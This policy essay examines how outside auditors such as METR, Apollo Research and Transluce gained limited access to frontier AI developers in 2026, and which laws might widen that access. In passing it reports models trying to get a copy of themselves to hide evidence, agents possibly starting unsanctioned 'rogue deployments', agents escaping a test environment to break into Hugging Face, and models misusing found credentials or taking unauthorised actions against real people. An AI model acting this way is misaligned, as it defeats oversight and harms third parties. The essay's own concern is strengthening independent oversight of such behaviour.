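The restriction had a plausible safety reason. A model that is good at exploiting software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a high price would not have separated attackers from defenders. But the restriction also let Anthropic choose who could check its claim about the leap. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

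That month Anthropic released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, as Fable 5.2's still do, so access came to depend on what customers asked as well as who they were. This would seldom affect the clinic-software firm, because patients rarely ask about cyberattacks, but it would often affect an auditor testing for dangerous abilities, whose questions are mostly about such topics.

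### Reports that the provider reads first

Auditors with contracts can avoid some of these limits. OpenAI has given outside testers early checkpoints since GPT-4 and says they do open-ended testing with their own methods. In return, the testers usually accept restrictions on what they can publish.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR had an informal understanding that the team would check only for confidential information, and it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

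Some of METR's reassuring conclusions depended on what OpenAI told it privately. OpenAI shared incidents in which the model misbehaved, including attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR took it as a good sign that OpenAI had caught and reported these incidents. If METR had drawn an alarming conclusion from them, OpenAI could have stopped it from saying so. Nothing suggests that OpenAI would have done this, but a favourable report is weaker evidence when the company could have blocked an unfavourable one.

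METR had already obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a wider study of whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and a good deal of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company approved which non-public details METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies saw a week before publication but had no right to approve.

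These terms still gave the companies ways to avoid bad publicity. A company could leave the study without METR telling anyone, as long as it had not yet approved the release of any non-public information. Readers therefore can't know whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. Companies could also redact or anonymize details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

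METR acknowledged that it needed to stay on good terms with the companies and that this affected its choices. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These choices don't seem to have softened the main conclusion, which was that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not very robust ones. But a customer or regulator would have learned little about which company had the biggest problem.

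The outside investigation of the Hugging Face break-in had much narrower terms. The three researchers had agreed on seven questions with OpenAI and spent six days there, which allowed about two and a half person-days per question. OpenAI did not let them query the main model and could redact their report. An agreed list of questions keeps a short visit focused, but investigators usually learn what to ask only after seeing some of the evidence.

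### The pledges of September 2026

The break-in also changed what outside testers asked for. Apollo Research argued that no test of a final checkpoint could have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. By September 2026, the heads of the two leading American companies had promised deeper access. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September by promising independent evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

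Within days, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, would lead the work. Faculty would test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, which means how well a model's aims match what its developers intend. Embedded evaluators would be able to observe models during training, follow decisions about them and speak directly to employees.

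Anthropic and Accenture each expected to spend at least $1 billion over five years on building capacity for this kind of evaluation. That averages at least $200 million a year each, more than ten times the donation METR received through the Audacious Project in 2024. But Anthropic acknowledged that nobody had yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and it had no settled answer on funding. Accenture makes money by helping businesses adopt AI, a commercial interest that makes its independence as an auditor harder to establish.

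OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted outsiders to examine its safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument that a company is adequately managing the risks of an activity. Assessors would check whether the evidence supported the argument, whether staff had kept to its conditions and whether training rewarded deception. OpenAI proposed grey-box access for tests of safeguards.

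The principles also gave companies time to fix problems before publication and let them request redactions. A delay makes sense for a new jailbreak, since publishing it early would help attackers. There is less reason to wait if the assessors find that staff ignored a condition of a safety case, because keeping that quiet protects no one outside the company. Even then, the company may need a few days to check the facts.

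Apollo Research was enthusiastic about the pledges but warned that they might not amount to much. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists the dangers as too little access, too few resources, and findings that carry little weight in the company's decisions. It proposes organising the work around specific safety claims, which the evaluators would try to verify or disprove. For example, if a company claims that its monitors cover every internal agent, an evaluator can test this by looking for an agent they miss.

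*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommended a more demanding timetable, with continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear way to escalate disputes. It recommended that companies start with the monitoring of their internal agents, those agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. A single visit isn't enough, because a company may change its agents' permissions soon after the evaluators leave.

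### METR at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic began before the pledges. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data.

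METR examined how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and how much of the increase came from AI doing the research. It estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain about this estimate, and would not have been surprised if progress had been closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

Readers can check only part of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and the assessment discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could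 not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

Readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. Another expert might have reached a noticeably different estimate from the same evidence, and outsiders have no way to find out.

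Anthropic's right to redact did not let it block criticism. METR also reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's August risk report after seeing a private version. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic let METR publish this disagreement, although it could still remove non-public evidence supporting it.

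### Four organisations at OpenAI

OpenAI signed its first agreements in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which have quite different jobs. OpenAI promised them some of the resources its own researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each assessment needed.

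Apollo's access arrangement is the broadest on paper. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside OpenAI for four months, investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

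METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. It can sample the relevant checkpoints and read records of the model's attempts and of what the monitors flagged. OpenAI chose the run, but METR sets its own priorities within it. OpenAI's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), also mentions a preliminary agreement for METR to test OpenAI's monitoring systems.

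Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, will analyse the internals of OpenAI's. This is an advance in access, since in January Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model. But the findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use them to improve training. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish some of its findings, but its role is closer to a consultant's than an auditor's.

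The nonprofit research lab Transluce has published the fullest account of its access terms. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. Transluce staff will review the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and cheating. They will have access to a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally, along with raw chains of thought and many past transcripts.

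OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access as it goes along. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report.

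Publishing the refusals gives Transluce some leverage. A provider can turn down a reasonable request in private without consequence, but it may not want to explain the refusal to journalists. The committee offers a different kind of protection, because its members can read evidence that the public can't. But it is part of OpenAI's governance, and the public would have to trust it to act.

### What the auditors may publish

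The contracts of 2026 gave auditors progressively more freedom to describe their limits, though not always more freedom to publish evidence.

| Work | What the provider could restrict | What the auditor could disclose about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | The whole post needed approval | METR described the terms in the approved post |
| METR at Anthropic | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether the findings depended on it |
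| Transluce at OpenAI | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which requests OpenAI refused |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, and anything learned from staff that OpenAI won't confirm | How redactions and refusals to confirm affected the conclusions |

Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, which is a serious gap. Apollo's case for embedded evaluators rests partly on the danger a model poses inside the company before release. If Transluce found that such a model often deceived the staff who used it, Transluce could tell the board's committee but could not publish the result. It could publish only its results on released models, which outsiders can already test to some extent.

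OpenAI may not ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable, but it may ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind it. This weakens the protection for critical findings, because a company can easily dispute a conclusion published without its evidence.

Apollo's rule about conversations with staff is stricter. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the monitor's records. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule is sensible because one engineer may be mistaken, but it also means that employees' statements are mainly useful for finding the relevant records.

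### Short of an employee's access

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None of the four can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work.

Apollo may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else contacts Apollo's team, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This is likely to deter the people evaluators most need to hear from. An engineer worried about a cover-up won't want the company to know about the conversation before it starts.

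OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek official statements about things they learned informally. That is a fair defence of a first attempt, and a six-week pilot will probably reveal problems nobody could have foreseen. But a lack of standards doesn't explain why OpenAI chose, two months after Altman's pledge, to withhold access to Slack and require approval for conversations.

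Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI was acting voluntarily, but he concluded that the agreements fell short of the pledge. OpenAI had presented them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's 12 September promise. Mowshowitz read this as an apparent retreat from that stronger promise.

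EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI was limiting Apollo's pilot to "one part of one model's training". Apollo had already considered the terms too weak for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits might prevent it from reaching a definitive finding.

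Meinke's complaint is hard to reconcile with the four broad questions Apollo announced in November. OpenAI could reasonably reply that it had promised access in stages, starting with selected models and checkpoints. But a narrow scope would matter a great deal here, because if Apollo found no sign that one part of one model's training encouraged subversion, the cause could still lie in another part or another model.

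A shortage of people doesn't explain the gap. If all six of Apollo's staff work full time for four months, they will put in just over 100 weeks of work, nearly four times what METR spent at Anthropic, but METR examined how fast the whole company was progressing. Even a large embedded team can see very little if the provider sets a narrow scope.

### Why providers hold back

Providers have good reasons for caution, because outside tests can harm people who aren't involved in them. OpenAI described a set of cybersecurity tests in which a mistake in the testing environment connected its models to the public internet, although the testers had told the models they had no internet access. In one test, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so a model broke into the real one. The security company Irregular investigated and found that the model had also discovered and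 used login credentials for the site.

A misconfigured test is a reason to run tests in a carefully controlled environment, such as the on-site one OpenAI has set up for its embedded assessors, rather than a reason to keep auditors out. OpenAI's own agents also escaped a testing environment before they broke into Hugging Face, so the quality of the environment matters more than whether the tester works for the provider.

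Trade secrets are a stronger reason for limiting what auditors publish. Anthropic described its redactions to METR as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A method that doubles the speed of research would be valuable to a competitor. It could also make AI more dangerous if every company adopted it, so secrecy may serve safety as well as profit. Outsiders can't tell how much the redactions serve each purpose without seeing what Anthropic removed.

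Apollo Research has suggested that an independent third party could review sensitive internals and report only its conclusion. METR's assessment of Anthropic came close to this arrangement, but readers had to take an uncertain judgement on trust. A second auditor with the same access would help, because the two could reach conclusions separately and publish any disagreement without revealing the internals. Auditors can also reduce the risk of leaks by telling only the researchers directly involved about an unreleased model and referring to it by a code name.

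Providers and evaluators both have private information to protect. A provider's logs may contain customers' personal information, which it can't simply hand over. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators have secrets too, such as test questions that the developer must not see beforehand. They call protecting both sides a problem of mutual privacy.

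Embedding evaluators with a developer may make it harder for them to keep their tests secret. Transluce's staff will work on devices and infrastructure that OpenAI provides. Unless the two organizations agree on technical protections, OpenAI might be able to see which transcripts the staff open and which questions they ask. Transluce has less to lose than an auditor with its own secret test, because it is reviewing tests that OpenAI already has. For an auditor with a secret test, working on the developer's infrastructure could be the safest option for the model's weights but the riskiest for the test questions.

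Providers also worry that others will copy their models through distillation, which means training a new model on a better model's answers. OpenAI's security news page, *Security*, lists a September 2026 post about disrupting a coordinated distillation campaign. Raw chains of thought would be especially useful to a copier because they show how the model reaches its answers. Providers therefore hide them from ordinary customers, but METR and Transluce both obtained them, so the risk of copying doesn't justify withholding them from auditors under contract.

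### Whether tools or prices played a part

Price hardly comes up in the contracts that auditors have described. Anthropic gave METR free tokens, and OpenAI is covering Transluce's computing costs. Both companies could have used price to keep auditors away, but instead they kept control of which auditors got access, what they could examine and what they could say.

The providers' tools matter slightly more. Transluce can use only some of its own tools and tests on the models it examines. An auditor who can't install familiar software has to work with whatever the provider has installed, and may miss things. But this limit comes with working inside a secure environment and would be the same if OpenAI had never sold a coding agent. A discount on Codex doesn't change it.

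Commercial interests influenced some of the decisions. Anthropic cited other AI developers as the reason for its redactions, and its terms of service exclude competitors for a similar reason. In both cases it was protecting its lead in building models rather than making it hard for customers to switch. If every Claude customer could move to OpenAI at no cost, Anthropic would have at least as much reason to hide its research methods from OpenAI.

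Providers negotiate these contracts in private, so an auditor who was refused access might know of an unreported demand for money. But the published disputes are about scope, staff and redaction. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and is asking for permission to look at more.

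## What competition law and audit law would each change

Apollo has to ask OpenAI for any access beyond what their contract grants. Two kinds of law could change that. Competition and portability rules limit how a company may treat its customers and rivals, while audit laws require a company to let outsiders check its work.

### Tying and the Kodak case

Tying means selling one product only to customers who also take a second one from the same seller. US courts usually ask whether the two products are separate, whether the seller requires customers to take the second to get the first, whether it has market power in the first, and whether the tie affects a substantial amount of trade in the second.

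The best-known case about services for a product is *Eastman Kodak v. Image Technical Services*, which the US Supreme Court decided in 1992. Independent companies repaired Kodak's photocopiers and microfilm equipment, often for less than Kodak charged, until Kodak stopped selling them spare parts. Kodak argued that it couldn't exploit its customers because anyone who expected expensive repairs would buy another brand.

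The Court refused to end the case on that argument. Buyers often can't work out the lifetime cost of a machine in advance, and owners may pay more for repairs because replacing the machine would cost even more. A seller can therefore have market power over locked-in customers even if it competes hard for new ones. The repair companies later dropped the tying claim and won about $72 million for monopolisation, but an appeals court set aside part of the award.

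Anthropic's plans resemble Kodak's policy in some ways, with the model as the machine and the harness as the repair service. But Anthropic also sells the model through the API for use in any harness, so a case would concern a discount rather than a strict condition. In 2008 the federal appeals court that covers California set a test for discounts on bundles. The court subtracts the whole discount from the price of the product that rivals also sell, then checks whether the remainder covers the seller's cost.

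In the hypothetical plan, $200 buys a harness and up to $3,000 of usage at list price. For a subscriber who uses the full $3,000, the effective price of the harness is minus $2,800, which no independent company could match. But a subscriber who uses only $150 of tokens is effectively paying $50 for the harness. The outcome of a case would depend on which subscriber the court treated as typical.

Market power would be harder to prove. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that a hospital with 30% of local patients lacked the market power needed for an automatic finding of illegal tying. Anthropic had 40% of enterprise spending on models at the end of 2025. Many lower courts have limited the Kodak argument to sellers who change their policy after customers are locked in. Anthropic did change its policy, but Kodak's customers had bought expensive machines, whereas a Claude subscriber commits to a month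 at a time and OpenAI has paid businesses to leave Claude.

If independent harness makers won such a case, Anthropic might have to let subscribers use their plans in any harness. Auditors could then run a public model in an open harness at the flat rate, if the plan's terms allowed testing. Anthropic could also respond by raising the plan's price, as the provider in Xu and colleagues' theory may do when a rule forces it to be more open.

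Competition authorities have begun to examine how companies combine AI products with other products and services. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported that cloud companies' partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic could make it more expensive for the two developers to switch cloud providers. In July 2025, Italy's competition authority opened an inquiry into Meta's decision to build its AI assistant into WhatsApp. In December 2025, the European Commission opened an inquiry into WhatsApp terms that shut out rival assistants. The Italian inquiry most resembles the complaint about coding plans, since both involve a company using one popular product to win users for another.

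### Refusal to deal

A company can also refuse outright to sell to someone. The major providers all reserve the right to cut off competitors, but Brookings points out that Anthropic's ban goes beyond rival models and could apply to a customer whose coding or legal app competes with one of Anthropic's own.

Anthropic has cut off access to its models several times. In 2025 it cut off Windsurf, a startup with a coding app built on Claude, when OpenAI was about to buy the company. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Anthropic was also promoting its own coding tool, Claude Code, to many of Windsurf's customers. In January 2026 Anthropic blocked xAI, which had been using Claude through the coding tool Cursor.

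According to Brookings, current US law is unlikely to stop AI companies from cutting off competitors' access to their models, because the Supreme Court has held that refusing to deal with a competitor isn't necessarily illegal, even for a monopolist. The main exception is narrow. In 1985 the Court ruled against a ski company in Aspen that had ended a profitable joint ticket with its only local rival and then refused to sell the rival lift tickets even at full price. Anthropic likewise gave up a paying customer when it cut off Windsurf, but Windsurf could still use GPT or Gemini, whereas the Aspen rival had no other mountains to offer skiers.

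Brookings favours a new rule against unreasonable discrimination between similarly situated customers, an idea taken from a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator report. Under this rule, two companies that bought the same amount of Claude usage for similar coding apps could expect the same price and rate limits. Brookings doubts that Congress will pass such a rule soon.

The effect on the flat-rate discount would depend on whether Claude Code counted as a customer. If the rule compared independent harness makers only with one another, the discount could continue, because none of them gets it. If the rule also compared them with Claude Code, Anthropic would have to justify the discount, perhaps by showing that Claude Code costs less to serve.

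This rule would also give auditors some protection, because a provider would find it harder to close an auditor's account over a critical report while tolerating similar traffic from other customers. But the rule could also discourage providers from granting special access. If METR's access to raw chains of thought let fifty other organisations demand the same, a cautious provider might refuse everyone. A sensible rule would exempt safety testing when comparing how a provider treats its customers.

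### The EU's rules on switching

The EU's Data Act already regulates how customers leave providers of "data processing services", mainly cloud computing companies. Its switching rules have applied since September 2025. Providers must remove commercial, technical and contractual obstacles to switching or to using several providers at once, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*. An article on Mondaq explains that customers can move their data and digital assets to another service of the same type with no more than two months' notice.

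The law firm Taylor Wessing says providers may charge only their direct costs for a switch until 12 January 2027, after which switching must be free. Providers can still charge for ending a contract early and for some data transfers between clouds a customer uses in parallel.

Whether these rules cover model APIs is unsettled. The Act's definition requires on-demand access to a shared pool of configurable, scalable and elastic computing resources. Gauci, in *The EU Data Act and Generative AI*, argues that an API sold to businesses by the token meets this definition because the customer is in substance buying computing power. He thinks an ordinary chat app probably doesn't. The Commission's guidance excludes music streaming because its customers pay for music rather than computing, and people who use a chat app similarly pay for answers.

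That guidance isn't binding. The European Commission's *FAQ Data Act* (2026) says that its answers are not authoritative, and the law firm Latham & Watkins treats the status of AI services under the Act as unsettled. The Act also makes exceptions for services built mostly to one customer's requirements, but a standard API wouldn't qualify.

Even if the Act covers model APIs, banning exit charges would make little difference, because the main costs of leaving are rewording instructions, testing, and rebuilding what the provider stores. The right to export data could help more. Suppose the clinic-software firm would spend $15,000 of its $50,000 moving cost on recovering its agent's memory. If the provider had to hand over that memory in usable form, the firm would break even after about 12 months instead of 17.

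The Act also doesn't clearly help with the flat-rate discount. A subscriber loses the discount by changing harness while keeping the same model, which isn't a switch to another provider of the same service. The Act offers auditors even less, since Gauci finds nothing in it that would give them access to training data, model weights or model outputs as such.

The EU may also loosen these rules through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. It would create lighter switching rules for custom-made services and exempt some smaller providers, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. These changes are not yet law. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced national governments' position on the package's data rules. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

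### What the EU Code gives outside evaluators

Auditors get more from a different EU law, the AI Act, which requires developers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as loss of human control or help with weapons. Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one relevant to auditors.

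Meta refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainties and went far beyond the AI Act (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the European Commission's list of signatories either. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act, but they can propose other ways to comply.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant text, which treats testing before and after release separately. Before release, Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have qualified outside evaluators test the model as well as testing it themselves. Appendix 3.4 sets out what both teams should get:

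- adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, chains of thought, activations, gradients and the version with the fewest safeguards
- relevant information about training data and earlier tests
- enough time, with at least 20 business days given as suitable for most tests
- adequate budgets for computing, staff and engineering

On paper, this goes well beyond what most auditors had in 2025. But Charnock and colleagues note that the Code doesn't define "appropriate" access, and they designed their three access levels partly to fill that gap. A company can also skip outside testing if its new model is as safe as one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and finds no qualified testers. In the second case, it must account for the added uncertainty when assessing risk.

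After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators "adequate free access" to the version on the market that is most capable in terms of the risk concerned. The access includes that version's chains of thought and a matching version with the fewest safeguards. "Free" appears to mean free of charge, so auditors would not pay for tokens. The same exemption for similarly safe models applies.

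Signatories may not train on these evaluators' tests without permission or retaliate against the evaluators for publishing. In return, evaluators must follow the company's vulnerability disclosure rules, which can't delay publication by more than 30 business days except in unusual cases, such as when disclosure would materially increase the risk. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol had no such protection and needed OpenAI's approval.

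The main weakness of Measure 3.5 is that the company publishes the selection criteria and chooses among the applicants. It could accept three evaluators and call that adequate, and the measure gives rejected applicants no way to appeal. The measure also covers only models on the market, so it wouldn't help Transluce publish results about a model that OpenAI uses only internally.

The Commission itself has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand access to a model for its own evaluations and to fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the Commission's AI Office can order independent evaluations that include access to source code. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*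 says that the Commission prefers to talk with companies before using these powers.

The office may not have enough staff to use them often. When the Code appeared in 2025, the experts who led drafting of its safety chapter recommended expanding the AI safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to only 5 to 15 companies, but warned that the Act's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models.

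### State laws and the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a new model. It doesn't give evaluators a right of access. Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in at Hugging Face didn't trigger mandatory reporting, because the law requires reports only of certain critical incidents, mostly those involving death, injury or catastrophic risk outside an evaluation.

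New York's RAISE Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, takes a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece from the advocacy group Fathom, criticizes the laws in California, New York and Illinois for leaving developers "grading their own homework". Fathom campaigns for independent verification, so it has a stake in the argument. But a company can publish a framework without letting outsiders check whether its staff follow it.

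The federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would require such checks. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed it as referred to two House committees. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its audit duties depend on a developer's size over the previous three years.

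| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Over $50 million | Over $5 billion |
| Spending on AI development | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Outside check | Annual audit of whether it follows its own framework | The same audit, plus ongoing assessment of whether its safeguards are good enough |
| Who does it | A competent third party with no financial ties | For the ongoing assessment, a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department |

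For both the annual audit and licensed verification, the developer would have to provide timely access to the records, staff and systems reasonably needed for the work, including unredacted material. The developer could require confidentiality. For the annual audit, it could also require auditors to read documents on its premises and restrict their note-taking. Licensed verifiers would report at least every six months, cover internal use of models, and disclose any material limits on their access.

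Each report would also go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the findings before the government saw them. The developer could still redact the annual audit before publishing it, but would have to justify the redactions and send the government an unredacted copy.

According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the bill would give verifiers 72 hours to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could suspend the model's use. The bill would also stop states from imposing new requirements for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte defends this as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

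Federal review is voluntary for now. In August 2026, leading AI companies agreed to a White House framework under which they can give the government a new model for up to 30 days before release. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the administration kept the framework secret, including the list of "trusted partners" who get early access. The government reportedly wants nearly finished models, so the review would miss problems that arise earlier in development, and it appears to leave out models with published weights.

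*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, and that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for its release. Until the government publishes it, independent auditors can't tell whether any of them could qualify as a trusted partner. OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord are voluntary too.

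### A university team asks for access

Suppose a university team in Europe wants to study how often a closed model's reasoning reveals a plan to mislead the user. It needs the raw chain of thought for 10,000 conversations, and it needs the provider to keep the same model version available for a year so another team can repeat the study.

| Rule | Same version for a year | Raw chain of thought | Freedom to publish |
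|---|---|---|---|
| EU Data Act | No | No | No change |
| Non-discrimination rule | Only if similar customers get it | Only if similar customers get it | Some protection against losing the account |
| EU Code, Measure 3.5 | No | Yes, if the provider accepts the team | Yes, usually within 30 business days |
| FRONTIER Act | Only if an approved assessment needs it | Only if an approved assessment needs it | Subject to confidentiality rules |

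The Data Act might let the team move its prompts and records to another provider, and from January 2027 the team could leave without a switching charge. Neither helps, because the team wants to study this model. The provider would also probably call the model's hidden reasoning a trade secret.

A non-discrimination rule would help an audit team if the provider already offered similar customers what the team wanted. For example, if a bank had a contract that kept an old version running for a year, the team could ask for the same terms. The provider might reply that the team isn't comparable to a bank paying millions. To request the raw chain of thought, the team would have to compare itself with METR, and the provider could cite METR's security arrangements and confidentiality agreement as differences.

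Measure 3.5 comes closest to what the team wants. If the provider accepted its application, the team would get the chains of thought without paying for tokens and could publish what it found. But the duty applies to the most capable version on the market, so it could move to a new model halfway through the year. The measure doesn't require lasting access to one version, which Charnock and colleagues value partly because it makes it harder for developers to report only their best runs.

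The FRONTIER Act would give the team no access of its own. A licensed verifier could hire it as a subcontractor for its expertise, but the team would then have to follow the verifier's confidentiality rules, and the verifier would be responsible for the report. The team might therefore be unable to publish its study, even if it saw everything it needed.

Legislators could fill this gap by requiring providers to keep each tested version for a year after withdrawing it. A provider could store the weights and load them for a week when a qualified team asked to repeat a test, without running the old model continuously.

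### Objections to mandates

Security is the most serious objection, because the risk of a leak or misuse grows with each team given special access. To take an invented figure, if each team had an independent 1% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 3% with three teams and 26% with thirty.

Testing models with few safeguards is risky even when the testers have good intentions. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off key cyber safeguards. Measure 3.5 would give more organisations access to models with few safeguards.

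The Code partly addresses this by letting a provider vary the number of evaluators and the security rules for each kind of access. For example, many teams could read chains of thought, while only a few with secure facilities could work with the least protected version. Charnock and colleagues also suggest borrowing methods from other industries, such as accounts that expire automatically and logs of everything an evaluator opens. A mandate that gave every qualified applicant the same access would be much harder to defend.

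Cost is a weaker objection for the largest providers. The university team's 10,000 conversations would cost about $2,000 on Fable 5.2 with caching, assuming the same token use as in Kovalenko and Redchych's test. Giving fifty such teams free access would cost Anthropic at most about $100,000 in lost sales. Staff time would probably cost more, since someone has to vet applicants, set up secure access and answer questions. The FRONTIER Act limits its audit duties to developers that have spent at least $1 billion, and the Code lets smaller companies ask the AI Office for help.

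Auditor capture is harder to prevent. The FRONTIER Act lets a developer choose and pay its annual auditor, although the payment can't depend on the result. A developer could still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one the next year. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms that prevent this, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies. They also want a body that audits the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees accountants of US public companies.

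Licensing verifiers would provide some oversight. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensed verifiers to detailed technical standards written into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models improve. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a reason to report weaknesses, and perhaps to report too many. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier might keep its licence for years before anyone discovered its mistakes.

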